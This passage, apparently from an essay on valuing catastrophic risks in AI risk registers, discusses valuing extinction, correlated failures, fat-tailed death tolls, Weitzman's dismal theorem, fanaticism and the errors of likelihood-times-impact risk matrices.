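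*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends Keeney's result to risks that are not independent, and finds conditions under which more equal and more correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic. Keeney's conflict is less of an obstacle in the hospital example, because the developer can reduce the correlation without changing any patient's risk, so nobody has to bear an unfair share.

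Some ways of avoiding many deaths at once also reduce the expected number of deaths. If the developer sends each update to 10 hospitals first and withdraws it if it fails there, a faulty update kills 100 people instead of 10,000. This precaution is worth taking whether or not the register owner gives extra weight to catastrophes.

Using several different models is a harder choice. Suppose the hospitals split evenly among ten equally reliable models whose faults are unrelated, which may be optimistic if the developers trained them on similar data. Each failure would kill 1,000 people instead of 10,000, but failures would be ten times as likely, so the expected deaths would stay at 10 a year. The weighted loss would fall by 90% with a γ of 2, stay the same with a γ of 1, and rise by about 45% with a γ of 0.84.

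The owner can still justify some spending on diversity without a premium. If all 1,000 hospitals fail at once, none can take another's patients. Suppose 2,000 more people would die as a result, and that using ten models would save them because most hospitals would still be working. Diversity would then prevent two expected deaths a year, so at HSE's figure it would be worth up to about £4.5 million a year.

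## Valuing human extinction and permanent collapse

Human extinction is the largest death toll a risk register could contain, and the simplest way to value it is to multiply the world's population by the value of a statistical life (VSL). At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, 8 billion deaths come to about $114 quadrillion. That is about 900 times this year's world output, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $126.3 trillion.

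A US value is too high for most of the world. The projection by Pega and colleagues implies a global average of about 3.8 million international dollars today, which would lower the total to about 135 years of world output in the same unit, still more than anyone could pay.

### Why the sum is not a price

A price is what a buyer would pay or a seller would accept. Humanity can't pay 135 years of output in advance, and after extinction no one would be alive to use any compensation. The value of a statistical life (VSL) fails for extinction, as it does for any large risk, because people's wealth limits what they can pay.

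Suppose someone consumes $56,000 a year and has a VSL of $10 million. Suppose also that an extra dollar would matter four times as much to them if they had half as much to spend. The most they would give up this year to remove a one-off risk of death is

*x* = *cδV* ÷ (*c* + *δV*),

where *c* is their consumption, *δ* is the risk and *V* is their VSL. If *δV* is much smaller than *c*, the answer is close to *δV*, which is the usual calculation. As *δV* grows, the answer approaches *c* and never passes it.

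| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $982 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $35,900 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $53,000 |
| Certain death | $10 million | $55,700 |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is nearly right for the smallest risk but about 180 times too high for certain death. One person could raise the limit on what they can pay by borrowing, but humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

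Some people would rather treat the loss from extinction as infinite, a possibility raised in *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, an essay about asteroids. A register owner then couldn't use expected loss to rank a 10% chance of extinction above a one-in-a-billion chance, because both expected losses would be infinite. Barrett (2017) avoids putting money values on global catastrophes and compares safeguards by how much risk they remove per dollar. This works for choosing between two safeguards against extinction, but it can't show whether either is worth more than preventing fraud.

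A better question is how much people would pay to cut the risk of extinction by a stated amount. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points, the table shows that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is still a fair guide to what they would pay.

### Early estimates

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of an asteroid strike that killed everyone at $600 trillion, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book. Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future people, and valued each life at $50,000.

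The weak point in Posner's estimate is the value of $50,000 per life. He used $2 million per life for more likely disasters but this far lower value when the probability was below one in a million. He therefore priced a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. The magazine Reason reports that he also put a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. Parson objects that people already pay proportionally less to remove a smaller risk, so Posner did not need to reduce the value of each life as well.

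The number of future people counted affects the estimate even more than the value placed on each life. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that also uses $50,000 per life but includes everyone who might ever live. It puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion, 250,000 times Posner's figure, and would justify spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the size of the world economy at the time.

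*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) also uses asteroids as its example. RealClearScience quotes its conclusion that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. This is plausible as an upper limit. Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, so $16 billion a year would come to $1.6–16 million per death prevented if it removed the whole risk.

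The expected toll is the usual measure in asteroid defence. Boslough (2019) calls it a flawed proxy, used because nobody can objectively quantify irreplaceable losses.

### Cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes, even if future generations are given no weight. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so most of their scenarios could leave survivors. Starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe.

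They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that these would cut the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, each American's risk of dying in one would fall by 0.055 percentage points, which prevents 181,500 expected deaths in a population of 330 million. At a low value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test without counting anyone else.

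The estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is doubtful. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. If the true cut were 0.06 points, the benefits would no longer cover the $400 billion cost.

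The result also provides little information about AI in particular, because biological defences make up most of the cost and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Under the same cautious values, a $10 billion AI programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether such a programme would achieve it.

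### Jones's model of AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same kind of sum. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. He then builds a model in which people choose how much consumption to give up before a single moment of danger. Spending *x* lowers the risk of extinction from *δ*₀ to

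*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*),

where *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove and *α* is how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger comes after ten years, money can remove half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Only people now alive count.

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5%. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, still counting only living people, optimal spending averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of them. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites the 8% as evidence that extinction risk deserves attention even if unborn people count for nothing.

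These percentages are hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Ten years of payments at 15.8% come to about $88,000 per person and lower each person's risk by 0.33 percentage points. The payments therefore total about $27 million per expected death prevented, while the model values a life at $10 million.

The cause seems to be a mismatch in time periods. The March 2025 version of the paper counts ten years of payments when calculating how much risk they remove, but only one year when calculating their cost. When both calculations use all ten years, the first dollar spent reduces risk by an amount worth about 42 cents at the baseline values, so the best amount to spend is zero. Valuing one future generation raises the best amount to about 5% of GDP a year. The published version by Jones keeps the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases without valuing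 future generations.

The $100,000 per person is still a sound starting point, as an upper limit on what removing the whole risk is worth over several years. Whether a programme is worth funding then depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Shulman and Thornley assume about 28 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones does in his baseline, which is why their programme passes a cost-benefit test and his, with the units corrected, does not. Neither assumption is based on data. An AI developer who wants to justify a safety budget would learn more from evidence on risk reduction per dollar than from a better VSL estimate.

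### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most readers to think the opposite.

With 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion more than peace does, and the second kills 80 million more than the first. If only deaths count, the first gap is 99 times as large. Parfit's view depends on what would happen afterwards, and the argument for it has five premises:

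1. The survivors of the first war would rebuild, and humanity would then last for a very long time.
2. Far more people would be born in that time than the war had killed.
3. Their lives would be good on the whole.
4. It is a loss if good lives are never lived.
5. The loss is no smaller because those lives are far in the future.

If all five are true, killing the last 1% destroys much more than killing the first 99%. This doesn't require an astronomical number of future people. If the 80 million survivors had 1.3 million children in the first year and births then grew by 1% a year, the people born after the war would outnumber its victims in a little over 400 years.

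### Whether future people count

The most disputed premise is that unlived lives are a loss. It follows from the total view, which judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, including people who exist only in that outcome. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist aren't deprived of anything, so on this view the difference between the two wars is just the 80 million extra deaths.

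Parfit showed that, on the total view, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population whose lives are very good. Most people reject this implication. For example, if zero wellbeing marks the point where a life stops being worth living, a trillion people at a level of 1 have more total wellbeing than 10 billion people at a level of 80.

Person-affecting views have trouble with choices that change who is born. Suppose a policy makes the world much poorer in 2200 and also affects which couples meet. The people of 2200 would not exist without the policy, so it makes none of them worse off if their lives are worth living. Yet most people think the policy is wrong. Most people also think it would be bad to create a child who would only suffer. Anyone who accepts that but gives no weight to creating a happy child has to explain why the two cases differ.

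The Australian Treasury lecture calls it hard to believe that extra good lives have no value, and points out that parents think about great-great-grandchildren and policymakers talk about leaving a better world. These examples support the claim less than they seem to, because someone can want future people to have good lives without thinking that there should be more of them. A person-affecting view can also count the wish for descendants, since people now alive have that wish.

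Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund measures such as refuges to help civilisation recover, as far as living people are willing to pay for them. They reject a policy that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny cuts in risk, and no democracy would keep it. These are good reasons for a government to limit its spending, but they don't show that the loss is small.

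Extinction would be an enormous harm even if only people alive today counted. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an online essay, subtracts the world's average age of 38 from its life expectancy of 70.5 and estimates that people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 260 billion life-years across 8 billion people. The true figure is higher because people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5.

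### Whether the future would be good

Even on the total view, extinction is a loss only if the future would have been good on average. The average could be zero or negative even if a good future is the most likely outcome. For example, if there is an 80% chance of a future worth 1 and a 20% chance of one worth −4, the average is zero.

Animals are one source of doubt. The Australian Treasury lecture says that vertebrates capable of feeling may outnumber humans by between 1,000 and 100,000 to 1, and cites an argument that their lives may contain more suffering than wellbeing. Human survival might then matter mainly because people could one day reduce that suffering, though they could also increase it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes futures in which trillions of artificial minds suffer while doing computational work, if such minds can feel at all. Nobody has a reliable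 way to weigh these futures against good ones, so the third premise is more hoped for than established.

### Discounting and later risks

Economists discount future money partly because people expect to be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. That is no reason to discount lives. If a life counted for 5% less with each year of delay, one life 500 years ago would count for as much as about 39 billion lives today, which is more than the number of people now alive.

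Small discount rates also matter over long periods. If the same number of people live in every future year and each year counts for a fraction *r* less than the one before, the whole future is worth about 1/*r* times as much as the present year. That is 20 years' worth at 5%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Discounting lives at an ordinary government rate therefore gives the distant future hardly any weight. The case for a rate near zero is strong, because when people are born seems no better a reason to ignore them than where they are born.

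The risk of extinction in later centuries has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, and it is not arbitrary. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the coming century. If extinction risk stayed that high in every century, preventing extinction today would gain humanity only about 550 years on average. If the risk instead fell to 1 in 10,000 a century, the average gain would be about a million years.

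Anyone who thinks that extinction risk is very high now and that a vast future is at stake must therefore expect the risk to fall. Jones mentions economists who argue that we may live in a "time of perils", with enough technology to be in danger but not enough wealth to pay for enough protection. They could be right, but they are forecasting centuries for which there is no evidence yet. If the risk does not fall, extinction is still about 17 times as bad as the loss to living people on the total view (550 years of 8 billion lives is 4.4 trillion life-years), but this is far less than the usual talk of trillions of future people suggests.

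### Collapse and permanent authoritarian rule

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People could survive the second kind, so a death count is a poor measure of it.

If civilisation collapsed, 90% of people died, and the rest lived at half their former quality of life, people alive today would lose about 247 billion life-years (234 billion from deaths and 13 billion from worse lives). On a person-affecting view, that is 95% as bad as extinction, whether or not civilisation recovers.

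On the total view, how bad a collapse is depends almost entirely on whether humanity recovers. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years at its present size, a collapse that took 1,000 years to repair would be at most 0.1% as bad as extinction, while a permanent one would be 95% as bad. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. If so, a register owner who gives collapse and extinction the same score because both kill billions makes a large mistake on the total view but almost none on the other view.

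Permanent authoritarian rule need not kill anyone, so its loss would be zero if measured by the value of a statistical life (VSL). If an AI-backed regime took over the world and made each person's year worth 30% less, living people would lose the equivalent of 78 billion life-years, which is 30% of the loss from extinction. The 30% is a judgement about how much freedom matters, and wages and surveys offer little help in setting it. If the regime were so cruel that most lives were worse than no life, it would be worse than extinction on the total view.

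The other large judgement is how long the regime would last. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it would last about 100 years on average. Grey and Segerie count a stable regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, and AI surveillance of hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic one, from which societies can generally recover. Someone living under a new regime could not tell which of the two it was. AI might make regimes last longer, because surveillance software doesn't change sides as soldiers sometimes do. That is a reason to expect a lower yearly chance of falling, but not a zero chance.

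### One scenario, three rankings

Suppose a register gives human extinction caused by AI a 0.1% chance over the next decade. It also gives a 5% chance to an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 200 million people, and a 1% chance to a worldwide authoritarian regime like the one above that would last exactly 100 years. These probabilities are invented. The table shows expected losses in millions of life-years, with ranks in brackets.

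| Entry | Only people now alive | Future people too, discounted at 1% a year | Future people too, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 0.1% | 260 (3rd) | 800 (2nd) | 8,000,000 (1st) |
| Pandemic, 5% | 325 (2nd) | 280 (3rd) | 325 (3rd) |
| Authoritarian regime, 1% | 780 (1st) | 1,500 (1st) | 2,400 (2nd) |

The last two columns assume that if humanity survives the pandemic, its population stays at 8 billion and later births make up for the deaths. The last column also assumes that humanity then survives for a million years.

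Extinction moves from last to first, although its probability and death toll are the same throughout. If only living people count, its probability would have to triple for extinction to tie with the regime. In the last column, the probability could fall to about 1 in 3 million and extinction would still tie for first, so extinction would rank first even if the probability estimate were very poor.

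The order in the last column also depends on the assumption that the regime ends after a century. If it lasted as long as humanity, its expected loss would be 24 trillion life-years, three times that of extinction. The owner of such a register should state which people each entry counts, the discount rate, and the assumed duration of the harm, because better forecasts of the three events would not determine these choices.

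## When the worst outcomes dominate the average

The hypothetical pandemic in the last table kills exactly 200 million people. A real one could kill anywhere from a few thousand people to several billion, so its expected loss is an average over all possible tolls, weighted by their probability. If the distribution has a fat tail, very large losses are likely enough to dominate that average, and the estimate depends mostly on events that nobody has seen.

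### A power law with a cap

Suppose an AI-enabled attack, if it happens, kills at least 1,000 people. Under a power law, the chance that it kills *x* people or more is (1,000/*x*)^α. If the exponent α is 1, a toll ten times as large is ten times rarer, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. Nothing can kill more people than there are, so the distribution also needs a cap, here 8 billion. With a minimum *L* and a cap *H*, the average toll is

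mean = [α*L* ÷ (1 − α)] × [(*H*/*L*)^(1−α) − 1] ÷ [1 − (*L*/*H*)^α],

for any α except 1. The last bracket is almost exactly 1 in these examples.

| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 1,780 | 2,690 |
| Chance of more than a million deaths | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Mean deaths, cap of 8 billion | 5,750 | 272,000 |
| Share of that mean from events that kill over a million | 22% | 94% |
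| Mean deaths, cap of 80 million | 5,370 | 66,700 |

The typical attack is about as deadly in both columns, but the mean is 47 times as high with the lower exponent. The cap hardly matters when the exponent is 1.2, because the mean would be only 6,000 without one. With an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite without a cap, so the result depends mostly on the cap chosen.

The exponent is hard to estimate from past events. An estimate from *n* events has a standard error of about α/√*n*, so an estimate of 0.9 from ten events is consistent with anything from about 0.3 to 1.5. More events would narrow the range, but only if the largest events follow the same curve as the smaller ones. With an exponent of 0.7, nearly half of the mean comes from attacks that kill over a billion people. Only about 1 attack in 21,000 is that deadly, so a record of 72 attacks would almost certainly include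 none.

### The evidence from pandemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb estimate a tail parameter of 1.62, equivalent to a tail exponent of about 0.62.

An exponent that low implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because a death toll cannot exceed the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale of death tolls, fit the power law on the stretched scale, and then convert back. A toll of 150 million becomes about 151 million, so the observed data barely change, but a toll equal to the world's population (7.7 billion in 2020) becomes infinite. The method raises the average from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million because it allows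 for epidemics larger than any on record.

Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is much less certain than their description of pandemics as "extremely fat-tailed" suggests. The standard error of the tail parameter is 0.52, so a 95% range for the exponent runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes both columns of the table. They also randomly altered every death toll by up to 20%, 10,000 times, and kept finding an apparently infinite mean. That is a good check against errors in old records, but it doesn't make up for having only 25 epidemics above the threshold.

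Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, instead fitted the same data with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite. It fits all 72 epidemics well, and data simulated from it reproduce the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. Corral also found that the power-law exponent, which is 0.34 at a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, rises as the analyst raises the threshold, as it would if the data were log-normal. The power law described the data about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

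This is a strong objection to the claim that the data prove a power law, but it is no reason to worry less about pandemics, because a finite mean can still be very large. With Corral's own parameters, the log-normal has a mean of about 25 million deaths, or 11 million if deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Both are higher than the 7 million from the power law.

Fat tails are also plausible for any harm that spreads by copying itself, which could include malware. Taleb notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has no finite mean. Starting from one case, 20 doublings produce about a million cases and 30 produce about a billion, so if the true growth rate is 50% higher than estimated, the toll can be about 1,000 times higher.

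### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues that cost-benefit analysis gives no stable answer for some catastrophes. He calls this the dismal theorem. It starts from uncertainty about the scale of the damage, which people have to estimate from a limited number of observations, few of which are of catastrophes.

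Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary creates a fat tail even if there wasn't one before. If shocks to the economy follow a bell curve of known width, very large shocks are extremely rare. But when people have to estimate the width, they must average over many possible bell curves, including very wide ones, and the averaged curve has a power-law tail. More observations make this tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes it.

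The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption nears zero. In Weitzman's numerical example, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and utility itself falls without limit. Finally, the theorem assumes that damage can bring consumption arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the chance that consumption halves at least *m* times is proportional to 1/*m*^10. Going from 10 halvings to 20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times rarer but makes an extra unit of consumption about a million times more valuable. Going from 20 to 40 makes the outcome 1,000 times rarer again but makes an extra unit about a trillion times more valuable. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, and so is the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed unit in the future.

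Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a floor on consumption. The floor depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation, expressed as a multiple of one person's yearly consumption. In the numerical example, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. If λ is 100, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, the floor is about 1% and an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth now. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1% and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much. The answer is finite, but it depends on the value placed on civilisation and, by the theorem, grows without limit as λ does.

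William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, credits Weitzman with an important point about the choice of distributions in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), but concludes that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't hold in many uncertain situations. A later paper by Nordhaus traces the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. In bank fraud, for example, criminals can't steal more than the accounts contain, so the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is below that limit.

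*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) replies to two of Nordhaus's other objections. Nordhaus objected that the utility function produces extreme results. Weitzman answered that Nordhaus uses the same function in his own climate models, so their results also depend on it. Nordhaus also objected to how Weitzman pooled 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Weitzman had treated the studies as different models, whereas Nordhaus treated them more like repeated observations from one correct model, which makes extreme warming less likely. Weitzman replied that even if the chance of more than 6.4°C of warming fell from 5% to 2%, it would still be disturbing.

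Weitzman's more important reply is that even if physics limited the warming, the loss of welfare would have no limit except something like the value of civilisation, which nobody knows. He accepts that the problem disappears when people have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited, so the two economists disagree mainly about how often people have that knowledge. People don't have it for a loss-of-control scenario that could end in extinction.

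The theorem still doesn't justify unlimited spending, because the infinite price applies only to the first guaranteed unit of future consumption. If society could guarantee itself 1% of present consumption, an extra unit would never be worth more than 10,000 times what a unit is worth today. But no store of food or money can provide that guarantee against extinction.

### Catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

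Even when every loss is finite, the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the future date. Welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so numbers closer to zero are better.

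| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent only one of the two disasters, even though each project looks worthwhile when assessed separately. People would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either disaster, and each project costs 35%. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both. After paying 40% for the first, they would pay only a third of what remains for the second, which is less than it costs.

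The other disaster also makes each project more valuable. People would pay 33% to prevent a disaster if it were the only threat, but 40% to prevent one of two, because a society that may already be poor has more to lose from a further halving. If a project cost 35%, an analyst who ignored the second disaster would wrongly reject it.

Martin and Pindyck also give an example with three catastrophes in which society should prevent the second and third but not the first, although preventing the first would be best if society could prevent only one. A register owner therefore can't always fund entries in ranked order until the budget is spent. This doesn't matter for most entries, since a hospital's software checks have no noticeable effect on national consumption. It matters for spending on the scale of Jones's 15.8% of GDP, or when many smaller projects add up to that much.

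### Fanaticism

Ranking risks by expected loss gives stranger results when losses have no upper limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^16 future lives has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so it ranks above an accident that is certain to kill 9,000 people. Fanaticism is the view that such rankings are right however small the probability, provided the loss is large enough.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to stop tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dominating a decision. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years and has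 less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

Someone who rejects the last ticket must either reject one of the swaps, however much it offers for a tiny extra risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Denying transitivity doesn't help a register owner, who can't rank risks if A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it rejects such a swap and reckless if it accepts the whole series. Recklessness is nearly the same as what the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls fanaticism. He defends fanaticism with a similar series of trades, arguing that it follows if a big enough increase in the stakes can always make up for a slightly lower probability.

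Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. They also argue that people who maximise expected utility when unsure which theory of value is right must act recklessly if they give recklessness any credence.

One way to keep the worst outcomes from dominating the average is to cap the score any outcome can receive. Suppose a register scores *N* deaths as *N* ÷ (*N* + 1 billion), which never reaches 1. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance then has an expected score below 0.001, so it can't outrank a certain loss of slightly more than a million lives. But the same formula ranks a certain loss of 100 billion lives, including future ones, as worse than a 98% chance of losing a quadrillion. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of ranking timidity, and think it is especially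 hard to defend for harms because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

They add that timid theories can let remote events that no one can influence determine which action is best. If the score covers everyone who has ever died in a disaster, a million new deaths count only a quarter as much when earlier disasters have killed a billion people. A safety budget shouldn't depend on ancient history in this way. The owner could avoid this by scoring only new deaths, but would then have to decide when one disaster ends and the next begins.

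Another way to keep the worst outcomes from dominating the average is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but the result then depends on how the owner divides up the risks. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1 in 10,000 risk counts if it is a single entry but is ignored if the owner splits it into 1,000 scenarios of 1 in 10 million each. AI risks are easy to split because one capability can lead to harm in many ways.

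A regulator can also keep the ranking unchanged and set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. This prevents a speculative scenario from taking the whole budget, but someone has to choose the limit, and a developer just below it has no reason to reduce the risk further. The limit also treats a million deaths and a billion deaths alike unless the regulator sets a separate limit for each.

Bounding the possible loss is the easiest way to avoid fanaticism to accept when a register counts only people now alive, because the world's population already sets a limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then has an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a death. Fanaticism becomes a practical problem when the register's owner also counts future people without discounting, since there is no obvious limit to how many there could be.

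### What a register can report

Few AI risk estimates are complete enough for these choices to matter. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that most published estimates measure what a model can do but not how likely harm is or how bad it would be, and that others describe scenarios without putting numbers on them. They also warn that analysts short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes.

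Touzet and colleagues recommend a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Level 0 names a hazard, level 1 gives a worst case, level 3 gives a single best estimate, and level 4 gives a risk curve, which is like an FN curve for any kind of loss. Level 5 gives a family of risk curves, for example one for each expert. The family shows how far the experts disagree, which a single curve can't show because it combines the variation in outcomes with people's lack of knowledge.

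Suppose a register gives the AI-enabled attack a 1% chance over the next decade, and two experts disagree about the exponent.

| | Expert A (exponent 1.2) | Expert B (exponent 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from attacks that kill up to a million | 45 | 162 |
| Expected deaths from larger attacks | 13 | 2,560 |
| Total expected deaths | 58 | 2,720 |
| Total at HSE's value per death | £130 million | £6.2 billion |
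| Chance of more than a million deaths | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 12,600 |

On Expert A's figures, the attack ranks just above the hypothetical bank fraud (an expected loss of £120 million). On Expert B's, it is about 50 times as bad. Averaging the two totals gives about 1,390 deaths, which neither expert believes, so reporting the range is more honest. Separating the larger attacks from the smaller ones shows that the experts disagree almost entirely about the larger ones. Their figures for the smaller attacks are within a factor of four of each other.

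The entry should also state its cap and who chose it. The cap here is 8 billion deaths, which leaves out future people. Lowering it to 80 million would cut Expert B's total to about 670 deaths and leave Expert A's almost unchanged.

A regulator would also need separate figures for the tail to apply a risk limit. Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They propose that AI developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. They concede that developers can't yet give firm guarantees for AI systems whose workings they don't understand, so for now a limit would have to rely on the estimated curves. If the limit were a 1 in 100,000 chance per decade of more than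 a million deaths, the attack would be within the limit on Expert A's curve but over it on Expert B's. The regulator would therefore have to decide beforehand which curve to use.

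## Putting unlike harms on one scale

The two experts on the AI-enabled attack disagreed about only one kind of harm, deaths. Most register entries involve several, such as deaths, lost money, interrupted services and public fear. Owners usually score each kind on a scale with a few levels and then do arithmetic with the scores, which can put the risks in the wrong order.

### Errors in risk matrices

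Many registers rank entries by their likelihood score multiplied by their impact score. The table does this for two invented entries, using the bands from the UK's National Risk Register.

| Entry | Likelihood (score) | Deaths (score) | Product of scores | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical chatbot | 6% (4) | 50 (3) | 12 | 3 |
| AI-enabled attack on a water supply | 0.9% (2) | 5,000 (5) | 10 | 45 |

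The chatbot ranks first, although its expected death toll is a fifteenth of the attack's.

These scores should be added rather than multiplied. Each level on the UK's likelihood and death scales is about five times the one below, so the scores behave like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying likelihood by deaths. Multiplying the scores ranks entries too low when one score is high and the other is low, and rare catastrophes are the most uneven entries in a register. For example, scores of 1 and 5 have a product of 5, while scores of 3 and 3 have a product of 9, even though typical entries in those two cells have about the same expected deaths. Adding the scores would give the chatbot and the attack 7 each, which is better but still hides the factor of 15.

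Multiplication is not the only problem with risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%, and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. The blog Eight to Late (2009) works through the proof, which assumes that likelihood and impact are independent and evenly spread. Under these assumptions, errors are possible whenever one risk is rated medium and the other is rated high or low. This is because matrix cells are rectangles, while risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that can pass through cells with different ratings.

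The errors are worse when the more harmful risks are also the rarer ones. Suppose likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, a matrix divides both at 0.5 to make four cells, and the likelihood and impact of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both axes falls in the low cell, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 falls in a medium cell, with an expected loss of 0.065. Every risk in the low cell of this register has a higher expected loss than every risk in a medium cell, so ranking the risks at random would be more accurate than using the matrix. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since small failures are common and disasters are rare.

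These flaws appear even in technical papers that recommend risk matrices to the oil industry, according to a summary in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers.

### Averaging over severity levels

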